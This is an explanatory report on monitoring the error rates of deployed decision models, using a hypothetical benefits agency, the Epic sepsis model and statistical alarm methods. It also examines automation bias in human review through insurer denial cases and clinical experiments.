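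The calculation depends on how the agency decides that a case is unfamiliar. It also misses concept shift entirely, because an application can look familiar and still have a new right answer. Unlabelled data (cases whose right answers nobody has established) cannot reveal such a change. In the savings limit example, any statistical test that used only the applications and the model's recommendations would give the same result whether or not the government had changed the rule.

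Methods that estimate accuracy without labels must replace the missing labels with an assumption. Reweighting assumes that the right answer for a given case has not changed. Other methods assume that the model's stated probabilities remain accurate, or assume a limit on how often a substitute measure of error is wrong. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes assumptions about the accuracy of a model's probabilities as difficult to validate.

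### Outcomes that nobody sees

A system's decision can affect whether anyone learns the right answer, so new labels are not a random sample of cases. Researchers call them selective labels. For example, a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan, and a benefits agency might learn that it wrongly refused someone only if that person appeals.

Suppose the agency wrongly refuses 400 people and a quarter of them appeal and win, producing 100 successful appeals. If wrongful refusals doubled to 800 in the same year that a longer appeal form halved the share of people who appealed, the agency would still record 100 successful appeals.

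If the agency instead used its officers' decisions as labels, as DWP does, it would count the 1,600 errors they overturned and miss the other 400. The model's measured error rate would be 1.6% rather than 2%. If officers became less careful and caught only 60% of the errors, the measured rate would fall to 1.2% and the model would appear to have improved.

These mistakes can enter later training data, an effect known as feedback. If the agency retrains the model on past decisions, the 400 wrongly refused applicants appear in the data as people who were not entitled. The new model is then more likely to recommend refusing similar applicants, and officers who approve those recommendations add more wrong examples.

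A random audit avoids much of this problem because its result does not depend on who appeals. Suppose the agency refuses 19,400 people a year, including the 400 it refuses wrongly. If independent staff re-examined 1,000 randomly chosen refusals, they would expect to find about 21 wrongful ones. That would put the annual number of wrongful refusals between about 250 and 620, which is a wide range. The staff should not see the original decision, or they may repeat it.

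### The Epic sepsis model

The accuracy of one model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has varied widely between places, and feedback complicates measuring it. Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Outside evaluations of Epic's first version produced values from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

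Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, starting when each system introduced it. The new version sent alerts to clinicians, while the old one ran without alerting them. On the same encounters, the new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

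The second version is clearly better, but its performance still varied:

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | AUROC | Score needed to flag 60% of cases | Flagged encounters with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 39% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 44% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
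| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 72% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 60% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A hospital cannot safely copy another hospital's alert threshold. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to flag 60% of its sepsis cases, so Emory's threshold of 37 would have flagged fewer. Wong and colleagues suggest that differences in the mix of cases explain part of the variation. Sepsis that begins in hospital is harder to predict than sepsis that patients already have on arrival, and the two hospital systems with more early cases had higher AUROCs. Those two also had fewer complex patients, and with only four hospital systems the study cannot separate the two explanations.

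The share of alerts that are correct also depends on how common sepsis is. If sepsis became half as common at Emory and the model still flagged the same shares of patients with and without it, the proportion of flagged encounters with sepsis would fall from about one in four to one in seven. Staff who respond to each alert would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours.

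These figures exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood-count result by then. Wong and colleagues left them out on Epic's advice. At Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases, so the threshold that flagged 60% of the remaining cases gave a usable warning for only about 42% of all cases.

The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a body-fluid culture and antibiotics, among other criteria, so it missed any case that nobody treated. An alert could also prompt a clinician to order the tests and drugs that made the patient count as a sepsis case, and the model would then appear to have predicted sepsis correctly.

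Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy. They were partly reassured because sepsis rates did not change significantly after the new version arrived and staff were already used to alerts from the old one. But alerts could change which patients count as cases without changing the total, and earlier alerts may have affected the historical rates too. Any such effect would also favour the new version in the comparison, because only its alerts reached clinicians. The new version outperformed the old one by a wide margin at every site, so feedback is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but it makes the exact size of the improvement uncertain.

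### Monitoring with confirmed outcomes

An agency that collects labels from live cases still needs a rule for deciding when its error rate has risen. Repeating an ordinary significance test every week makes false alarms more likely, just as testing many groups does. At the 5% level, the agency would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year even if nothing had changed. A Bonferroni correction would be stricter than necessary, especially if the weekly tests used overlapping data.

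Podkopaev and Ramdas developed an alternative, which later work calls supervised risk monitoring. Its inputs are a labelled test set and a stream of labelled live cases, whose labels may arrive late or in batches. The agency first chooses how large an increase in error it will tolerate. The method then has three steps:

1. Calculate an upper bound on the error rate in the test set.
2. After each new label or batch, calculate a lower bound on the average live error rate since monitoring began.
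3. Raise an alarm if the live lower bound exceeds the test upper bound plus the tolerance.

The live lower bound must remain valid however often the agency checks it. A time-uniform confidence sequence ensures this by keeping the probability that the bound is *ever* too high at or below a chosen value, such as 2.5%. If the test upper bound also has a 2.5% chance of being too low, the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long monitoring continues.

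This guarantee holds for any kind of shift, including concept shift. It requires that cases be independent and that each individual loss lie within a fixed range, as a simple right-or-wrong score does. The labelled cases must also represent the live ones, so they could come from a random audit but not from a stream of successful appeals.

The choice of bound matters when errors are rare. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, allows for the largest possible variance. For the agency's 5,000 test cases, it gives a 97.5% upper bound of 3.9%, compared with 2.4% from the usual interval. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that bounds that adapt to the observed variance detected more harmful changes and needed fewer live cases. They also trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then distorted the images, with the tolerance set at 10 percentage points. Moving the digits within the image was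 arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye, but it was the only one that consistently and seriously reduced the network's accuracy. The monitor detected no drop in performance on undistorted images.

The method tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so it responds slowly to changes in long-running systems. If the error rate stays at 2% for 26 weeks and then jumps to 6%, the average takes almost nine more weeks to reach 3%. Starting a new test every week would shorten this delay but produce more false alarms.

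### Adding predicted outcomes

Confirmed outcomes are expensive, while unlabelled applications are plentiful. Prediction-powered risk monitoring, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, uses both. A second model predicts the right answers for unlabelled cases, and a small labelled sample corrects for its mistakes. In its simplest form, the estimate for each period is:

> predicted error rate on unlabelled cases + (true error rate − predicted error rate on labelled cases)

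Suppose the agency has 7,500 unlabelled applications and 500 labelled ones. The main model's error rate, measured against the second model's answers, is 4% on the unlabelled cases and 5% on the labelled ones. The true error rate on the labelled cases is 3.6%, so using the second model's answers overstates the rate by 1.4 percentage points. Subtracting this from 4% gives a corrected estimate of 2.6%.

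This estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, provided the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same live population. A good second model makes the estimate less variable, but a poor one can have the opposite effect. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply both predicted error rates by a factor *η*. They calculate *η* from earlier data and reduce it when the second model's predictions are not very informative.

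The alarm rule and the limit on false alarms are the same as before, but the bounds are based on the new estimate. The method needs at least one labelled case in every period. It is not always faster than using labels alone, because the corrected estimate can take a wider range of values, which loosens its bound. It is faster only if the second model reduces the variance enough to make up for the looser bound.

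In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, prediction-powered monitoring raised alarms slightly earlier than supervised monitoring. In one experiment, they gave an image classifier increasingly noisy pictures, one labelled and 15 unlabelled at each step. The classifier's average error passed the permitted limit at step 600. Prediction-powered monitoring raised an alarm at about step 760 and supervised monitoring at about step 800, while a method without labels raised none during the test. In another experiment, they gave a small language model harder questions from step 200. Its average error passed the limit at step 280. Prediction-powered monitoring raised an alarm at about step 500 and supervised monitoring at about step 530.

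Alarms came sooner with a better second model. With *η* calculated from earlier data, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest of five second models and at step 450 with the strongest. By default, these experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for a public agency, and a stricter limit would have delayed every alarm.

### Monitoring without outcomes

Sometimes labels arrive too late to be useful, for example when a model predicts an event months ahead. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) offers a method called D3M for this situation. D3M relies on the idea that models which fit the original data about equally well will disagree more about unfamiliar cases.

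D3M first trains a neural network whose last layer produces a probability distribution over possible outputs, from which it can draw many alternative sets of predictions. It then repeatedly samples held-out data and records, for each sample, the highest rate at which any alternative disagrees with the main model. These maximum rates show how much disagreement is normal.

After deployment, D3M calculates the same maximum for a batch of live cases. For example, if only 10% of the held-out samples reached a disagreement rate of 12%, D3M would raise an alarm when a live batch reached 12%. It requires neither new labels nor continued access to the training data, which can help when those data are medical records.

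The false-alarm limit applies to each batch, not to the whole period of monitoring. At a 10% level, weekly checks would produce about five false alarms a year even if nothing had changed. For an idealised version of D3M with two possible answers, Nguyen and colleagues prove that harmless shifts cause few extra alarms and that D3M will probably detect a harmful shift if it receives enough cases. The detection result holds only if maximum disagreement is higher on live cases than on the original ones. If a harmful shift does not increase maximum disagreement, D3M is unlikely to detect it, even with more cases.

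These proofs also assume that the right answer for a given case has not changed. D3M could not detect the new savings limit, because the applications, and hence the disagreement rates, would stay the same.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets in which they knew that the shift had reduced accuracy. At a 10% false-alarm level, it detected the problem in these shares of tests:

| Source of the shift | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
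|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-disease patients at different hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Newly collected photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Lymph-node images from different hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

In the heart disease results, the detection rate with 50 cases had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs. Nguyen and colleagues describe this noise as a shortcoming compared with other methods. Detectron, an earlier method that needs the training data and further training during use, detected 82%, 83% and 96% of the shifts with 50 cases.

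Another test of D3M used hospital records and a model that predicted death within 14 days. The model was trained on records from before 2018, and its accuracy hardly changed in later years, so D3M was correct to raise few alarms. When a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 was tested on data that included older patients, accuracy fell and D3M detected the change. This is encouraging evidence that D3M can detect shifts in the mix of patients, the kind of shift for which the theory was designed.

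### False alarms and delay

Every alarm rule has to balance two costs. A sensitive rule makes the agency investigate problems that don't exist, while a cautious one lets errors continue for longer. Zhang and colleagues give an approximate formula for the delay in supervised monitoring when the error rate is already too high at the start. With one labelled case at a time, it is:

> delay ≈ ln(1/*δ*)/(*λΔ* − *ψ*(*λ*)*v*), where *ψ*(*λ*) = −ln(1 − *λ*) − *λ*

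Here *δ* is the permitted chance that the live lower bound is ever too high, and *Δ* is the amount by which the true error rate exceeds the alarm threshold. The variance of a single result is *v* = *p*(1 − *p*), and *λ* is a parameter of the bound, set between 0 and 1. The table applies the formula to the benefits agency, using the *λ* that gives the shortest delay in each row. The agency's alarm threshold is 2.4% with no tolerance and 3.4% with a tolerance of one percentage point.

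| True live error rate | Alarm threshold | Cases needed if *δ* = 2.5% | Cases needed if *δ* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 2.4% | about 2,500 | about 1,100 |
| 6% | 2.4% | about 450 | about 200 |
| 6% | 3.4% | about 800 | about 350 |

The 3.5% row corresponds to the recession, which moved the agency's applications from an 80/20 split to 50/50. If the agency sampled 100 applications a week, it would take about 25 weeks to raise an alarm at the 2.5% level. By then it would have made about 145 more wrongful refusals than predicted. At the 20% level, it would raise the alarm after about 11 weeks and about 63 extra wrongful refusals. With a one-point tolerance, the threshold would be so close to 3.5% that the agency would need more than 100,000 cases, which is more than it receives in a year.

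Larger increases in error are quicker to detect, and *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds the same relation for a different monitoring method. Lowering the false-alarm limit *δ* adds relatively little delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm of 1/*δ*. Cutting *δ* eightfold, from 20% to 2.5%, only slightly more than doubles the delay.

If the agency starts a new test every week to avoid dilution, it can no longer keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below *δ*. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead cite a guarantee that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/*δ* steps. With weekly batches, that means at least 20 weeks on average for a *δ* of 5% and at least 100 weeks for a *δ* of 1%.

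Checking more cases shortens the delay before an alarm without causing more false alarms. Doubling the weekly sample to 200 would roughly halve the delay. Staff only need to re-examine the applications that the model recommended refusing, about a fifth of the total, because the others cannot contain a wrongful recommendation to refuse. If each re-examination takes six weeks, however, the alarm will come six weeks later. When the agency knows about a change in advance, such as a new savings limit, it can test the model on applications near the limit before the rule takes effect.

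## How human review enters the risk estimate

The agency's estimate of 400 wrongful refusals depends on its officers correcting four in five of the model's errors. Whether they do depends on how people behave when a computer has already given them an answer. Psychologists have studied this behavior since at least the early 1990s, starting with pilots.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output, or the lack of an alert, when other evidence shows the system is wrong. It leads to errors of commission, in which someone acts on a wrong output, as when an officer refuses an entitled applicant because the model recommended it. It also leads to errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system raised no alert, as when an officer overlooks an obviously false payslip because the model did not flag the application.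 Complacency is a closely related term for poor monitoring, in which people detect fewer malfunctions when a machine does a task than when they do it by hand.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two forms of the bias by what the person did with the contrary evidence. In weak automation bias, the person never consults the available evidence, as when an officer accepts a recommended refusal without opening the applicant's bank statements. In strong automation bias, the person knows the evidence and follows the system's output anyway, as when the officer reads the statements, concludes that the applicant qualifies and still refuses.

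The second officer's deference could be reasonable if the model is more accurate than the officer, and the benefits example partly supports this. The model recommends refusing 21,000 applicants a year, 2,000 of them wrongly. Suppose officers working alone would misjudge 10% of cases, whether or not the model was right. They would disagree with 1,800 of the wrong recommendations and 1,900 of the right ones, so an officer who disagreed with the model would be mistaken slightly more often than not. But if every officer deferred for this reason, they would catch none of the 2,000 errors.

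Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive whenever it exceeds what the system's abilities justify, however unsure the person feels. They imagine a loan officer who knows that a scoring system learned from data with few gig workers, but still accepts its high-risk label for an applicant with irregular, legitimate income. The reply is convincing when the officer has a specific reason to doubt the system, but less so when the officer only vaguely disagrees. A risk estimate doesn't have to settle whether the officer's trust is excessive, because the applicant loses the benefit either way. It must also include missed errors that Jovchevski and colleagues exclude from automation bias, such as those caused by an unreasonable workload.

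Algorithm aversion is the opposite error. People discount or override a system's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even when the system is more accurate than they are. This can cause harm that the agency's formula leaves out. The model correctly recommends approving 78,000 entitled applicants a year. If officers who distrust the model changed 1% of those recommendations to refusals, they would add 780 wrongful refusals a year, nearly twice as many as the agency expects from missed errors.

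### The miss rate that the formula needs

An agency might test its officers by giving them cases without the model's recommendations. It could multiply their error rate by the model's to estimate the rate of wrongful refusals only if the errors were independent, meaning that officers were no more likely to err on the cases the model got wrong than on any others. If officers misjudged 10% of cases and the model 2%, the estimate would be 0.2% of applications, or 200 a year.

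The formula requires the conditional miss rate, the probability that a reviewer misses the error when the output is wrong. It equals one minus the catch rate. An officer's error rate when working alone is a different quantity and is usually lower.

Officers can miss more of the model's errors than their overall error rate suggests, partly because the same cases tend to be hard for both. Suppose officers working alone misjudge 5% of simple applications and 30% of complex ones. If 80% of applications are simple, their overall error rate is 10%. But if complex applications account for 60% of the model's errors, officers would miss 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20% of those errors, even if they never saw the model's recommendation. The agency's assumed catch rate of 80% therefore makes no allowance for automation bias in this case.

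The catch rate also changes with the mix of applications. In the recession example, the model would make 500 errors on simple applications and 3,000 on complex ones. Officers would miss 25 and 900 of these errors respectively, or 925 in total, compared with 700 if the catch rate stayed at 80%.

The other reason is that reviewers usually see the answer they are supposed to check. Hospitals have a similar problem when a second nurse has to check a drug independently. Human Reliability (2024), a consultancy, describes research by Westbrook and colleagues, who found that nurses complied with mandatory double-checking more than 90% of the time but checked independently in only 1% of drug administrations. Where double-checking was mandatory, they found no significant association between it and medication errors. Those nurses were checking other people rather than software, but the study shows that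 a record of completed checks reveals little about whether they were independent. DWP avoids part of the problem by hiding its model's involvement from the employees who review referrals, though they and the model may still find the same cases difficult.

### Formulas for dependence

Engineers who assess nuclear plants have a standard way to allow for dependence between one person's error and the next. It comes from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann set out in a handbook. If *k* is the probability that someone fails at a task when nothing has gone wrong before it, the probability of failure after an earlier failure is:

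> conditional failure rate = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *k*

Here *a* is the degree of dependence, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. The handbook gives separate formulas for five levels, which Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine into this one. If the model's error counts as the first failure and the officer's miss as the second, a 10% miss rate becomes:

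| Dependence | *a* | THERP formula | Conditional miss rate | Wrongful refusals a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | *k* | 10% | 200 |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19*k*)/20 | 14.5% | 290 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6*k*)/7 | 23% | about 460 |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + *k*)/2 | 55% | 1,100 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100% | 2,000 |

The agency's 20% falls between low and moderate dependence. At high dependence, the officers' skill has little effect. Training that cut their solo error rate from 10% to 1% would reduce the conditional miss rate only from 55% to 50.5%.

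The five levels have a weak empirical basis. Swain and Guttmann wrote the handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and their 1980 draft covers tasks such as calibrating instruments and opening valves. They expected much of it to apply to other industrial plants, such as refineries, but acknowledged basing many of their figures on judgment because data were scarce. They preferred to calculate conditional probabilities from records of the two tasks. Yang and Park add that the values of *a* had no documented technical basis and that analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades, although Swain and Guttmann recommended revising them.

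Yang and Park's own estimates are too uncertain to replace the old ones. The two researchers used records of students operating a simulated nuclear plant to estimate the degree of dependence for eight example pairs of actions, and their results ranged from 20% to 100%. Each estimate relied on an assumed value of *k* and on 12 to 16 trials, in which only one or two students failed at both actions. In 2021 the NRC published a newer model of how a first failure changes the circumstances of later actions. These methods concern plant operators rather than benefits officers, so the agency can use the table to see how much dependence could matter, but not to choose a value for it.

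The 1980 draft also warns that inexperienced analysts most often go wrong by ignoring how the people in a system affect one another. Another common mistake is to assume that staff always follow their instructions. Both mistakes make the estimated error rates too low.

### Why an override rate is not a catch rate

An agency can easily count how often its officers change a recommendation. This override rate covers all outputs, right or wrong. If *e* is the model's error rate, *c* is the catch rate and *f* is the share of right outputs that officers change, then:

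> override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose officers change 2,000 of 100,000 recommendations, and the model's only errors are the 2,000 wrongful recommendations to refuse. The same override rate could then describe any of these teams:

| Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs changed | Override rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | 2% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2% | 50% |
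| 0 | 2,000 | 2% | 0% |

Trends in the override rate are just as ambiguous. If officers catch 80% of errors and never change a correct output, their override rate is 1.6%. That rate could fall to 0.8% because the model makes half as many errors, which would leave 200 wrongful refusals a year, or because the model makes as many errors as before and officers catch only 40% of them, which would leave 1,200.

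The override rate sets an upper limit on the catch rate. If a model is wrong 2% of the time and officers change only 0.5% of its outputs, they correct at most a quarter of its errors. To measure the catch rate itself, the agency needs cases with known right answers, such as errors it plants among the real applications.

### What lowers the catch rate

Reviewers find it harder to stay alert when errors are rare. According to the 1980 NRC draft, operators checking displays without alarms are most likely to notice an abnormal reading on their first check. Fatigue and the expectation that all is well then quickly reduce detection to a low level. A more accurate model could therefore weaken the review that follows it. If a new version halved the agency's error rate to 1% but reviewers caught 60% of the errors instead of 80%, there would still be 400 wrongful refusals a year.

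Time and effort also affect whether officers accept a recommendation. To accept a recommended refusal, an officer may only need to press a button, whereas overturning it could mean reading bank statements, calling an employer and writing a justification. An officer with a few minutes per case can't do all that for every applicant. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss research by Skitka and others suggesting that when information is hard to obtain, reliance on automation depends more on attention and effort than on beliefs about the computer's superiority. Telling officers that the model makes mistakes may then achieve little if checking remains slow.

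Some reviewers cannot reach the evidence. An officer who sees a score and a short summary, but not the underlying documents, cannot discover that the model misread a payslip. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that the system's design or the reviewer's workload can put evidence out of practical reach even when it is technically available. A log showing that an officer could have opened a file is therefore poor evidence that the officer checked it.

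Reviewers may also have reasons to agree with an output they doubt. The EDPS notes that they may fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves correct. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider risk-assessment tools particularly reliable but preferred to use them to reduce their own professional risk. They also describe US doctors who worry that a prescription-monitoring system will mark them as overprescribers if they depart from its recommendations. More accurate information would not remove these pressures, because these people already doubt the system.

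### Reviews of health-insurance claims

Human review under pressure is well documented in US health insurance, although courts have not yet decided the main allegations. Much of the evidence concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers receive a fixed payment per member to provide Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. An insurer that pays for less care keeps more of the payment. Since 2023, a federal rule has required a physician or other suitable professional to review any denial based on medical necessity.

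Ziegler's *AI-Generated Denials* reports that the US Department of Health and Human Services estimated that 13% of denied requests for care and 18% of denied requests for payment in its study met Medicare's coverage rules. The paper also cites official figures showing that insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients appealed 11.7% of these denials, and insurers reversed more than 80% of those appealed. Ziegler cautions that people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and that an insurer may reverse a decision because it has received new information.

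At least 9% of all denials in 2023 were reversed (11.7% × 80%). The share of all denials that were wrong could be much higher, since nobody re-examined most of them, but the 80% reversal rate does not apply to the people who never appealed. These figures also don't give a catch rate, because they cover only final denials and not any wrong recommendations that reviewers had already corrected.

The official figures do not isolate the effect of AI either. A Senate subcommittee found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating parts of the process. Ziegler acknowledges that insurers disclose too little about their tools for anyone to establish direct causation.

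*Distributing Risk in an Age of AI* (Schwarcz, 2026) recounts a ProPublica investigation into PxDx, a system that the insurer Cigna used to find mismatches between diagnoses and treatments. ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A doctor could not read a patient's file in that time, so if the report is right, this review could hardly have caught errors that only the file would reveal. PxDx reportedly matched codes, so human review can have this weakness even when the system doesn't use machine learning. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that patients asked a federal court in October 2026 to let them sue as a class of 3 million.

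Lawsuits against UnitedHealth and Humana concern nH Predict, a tool that predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Plaintiffs allege that the insurers treated its predictions as limits on coverage. In one suit, they also allege that employees who departed from the predictions faced discipline or dismissal. If so, reviewers had a strong incentive to agree with the tool. UnitedHealthcare maintains that its medical directors make the coverage decisions and that the tool only helps plan care. According to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025), a judge allowed two contract claims to proceed in February 2025. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true.

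The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate comes from the same lawsuit. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, explains that 90% is the alleged share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients allegedly appealed. On those figures, the known reversals affected fewer than two patients in 1,000. The tool's error rate among everyone else could be high or low.

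### A lower catch rate in the benefits example

Suppose the agency's officers face some of the same pressures and catch 40% of the model's errors instead of 80%. The expected number of wrongful refusals becomes:

> 100,000 × 0.02 × 0.60 = 1,200

The number of wrongful refusals triples because reviewers miss 60% of the model's errors instead of 20%. At the original catch rate, the model would have to be wrong on 6% of applications to cause as many. With a solo error rate of 10%, a 60% miss rate is slightly above the rate THERP gives for high dependence.

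With sampling error included, the range is about 970 to 1,430, which does not even overlap with the earlier range of 320 to 480.

The EDPS advises organisations to presume that decisions are automated when operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations. Under this advice, the agency would start with a catch rate of zero and an estimate of 2,000 wrongful refusals a year, and would lower that estimate only as far as evidence about its own officers allows.

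## Experiments on automation bias

Researchers usually measure a catch rate by choosing cases with known right answers, attaching an AI suggestion to each and making some of the suggestions wrong. They then count how often people reach the right answer despite a wrong suggestion. Most of the experiments below tested doctors and none tested benefits officers, so the results can show whether the agency's assumed catch rate of 80% is plausible but not what the true rate is.

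### Physicians trained to question AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 participants were physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose the patients in six short written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual references, and they were free to ignore them. The researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for 22 of the physicians and left the recommendations for the other 22 unaltered. They had set out their analysis plan in a protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), dated 28 May, about three weeks before the trial began.

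Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 73.3% in the group that received errors and 84.9% in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases in the group that received errors and 90.5% in the other group, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

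These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because only three of the six vignettes contained an error. If the two groups did equally well on the sound recommendations, the whole gap came from the vignettes with an error, where the first-choice diagnosis was right about 62% of the time (2 × 76.1 − 90.5), or about 54% if one doubles the adjusted difference instead. Both figures are well below the agency's 80%, even though these physicians had specific training in judging AI output and more than 12 minutes for each case.

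The trial does not show how the physicians would have done without AI. The comparison group received good advice, which may have helped, so part of the difference between the groups could be the loss of that help. The results do not distinguish physicians who would never have reached the right diagnosis alone from those who had it and gave it up. This distinction does not affect a risk estimate, but it matters to a hospital deciding whether to use the system or try a remedy such as the one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 similarly trained physicians.

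### Radiologists and wrong prompts

The largest effects come from radiology. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a newly developed AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias and gives these results:

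| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column is close to what the agency needs, because it shows how often people still gave the right answer when the output was wrong. The agency would wrongly refuse about 1,600 people a year if benefits officers caught 19.8% of errors, and about 1,090 if they caught 45.5%. The radiologists made 324 ratings when shown a wrong suggestion, so chance cannot plausibly explain drops of 37 to 60 points.

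Like the Pakistani trial, this study uses correct suggestions as its comparison, and these may have raised the figures in the middle column. BI-RADS categories are also a matter of degree, and a radiologist who would have chosen the neighbouring category without AI still counts as wrong. The figures therefore reflect both deference to the system and ordinary disagreement about how to grade a mammogram.

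*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment that did include unaided readings. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, on 20 brain scans. They read every scan twice, once with AI and once without. Some of the AI's marks were false alarms on harmless features, such as the natural widening where a small artery branches off. Readers should have rated these scans as unremarkable:

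| Readers | Rated unremarkable without AI | Rated unremarkable with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Inexperienced readers did much better with no advice at all, so the loss of good advice does not explain the fall in their performance. The exact 95% interval for 7 out of 30 runs from 10% to 42%. The real uncertainty is greater, because 30 readings per group would mean about three people reading ten scans each. The reassuring result for very experienced readers has the same problem. If the two sets of 30 readings were independent samples, the interval for the change would extend about 24 percentage points in each direction, so the experiment could have missed a substantial effect.

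Both experiments mainly concern errors of commission. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade-press report, shows that an AI can also mislead people by failing to mark something. In the experiment it describes, the AI left some cancers unmarked, and the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed fewer and shorter looks in these cases. That fits the weak form of automation bias, in which people skip the evidence.

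Experience seems to protect readers in two of these experiments, but an older study found a loss among the most skilled readers. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) summarises this study, in which Povyakalo and colleagues examined computer-aided detection, an earlier kind of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The software raised sensitivity by 1.6 points among the readers who were worst at telling cancers from healthy tissue, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six who were best at it. This doesn't strictly contradict the other results, because Povyakalo and colleagues averaged over right and wrong prompts, and skilled readers have little to gain from right ones. But it does mean an agency shouldn't assume its best officers are safe. A team with equal numbers of both kinds of reader would show an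 average loss of about 6.5 points, which would hide the weaker readers' gain and understate the stronger readers' loss.

### Pathologists and a model's own errors

Researchers who plant errors in a model's output also decide how obvious those errors are. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, avoided this by using a working model that made its own mistakes. They trained it on images from only one of the three collections they used. It was highly accurate on about half of the 20 tissue images in the study and made substantial errors on the rest, which they attribute to distribution shift between the collections. The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two trainees and one other member of pathology staff, and more than half had over 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each image, first alone and then, two weeks later, with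 the model's estimate on screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

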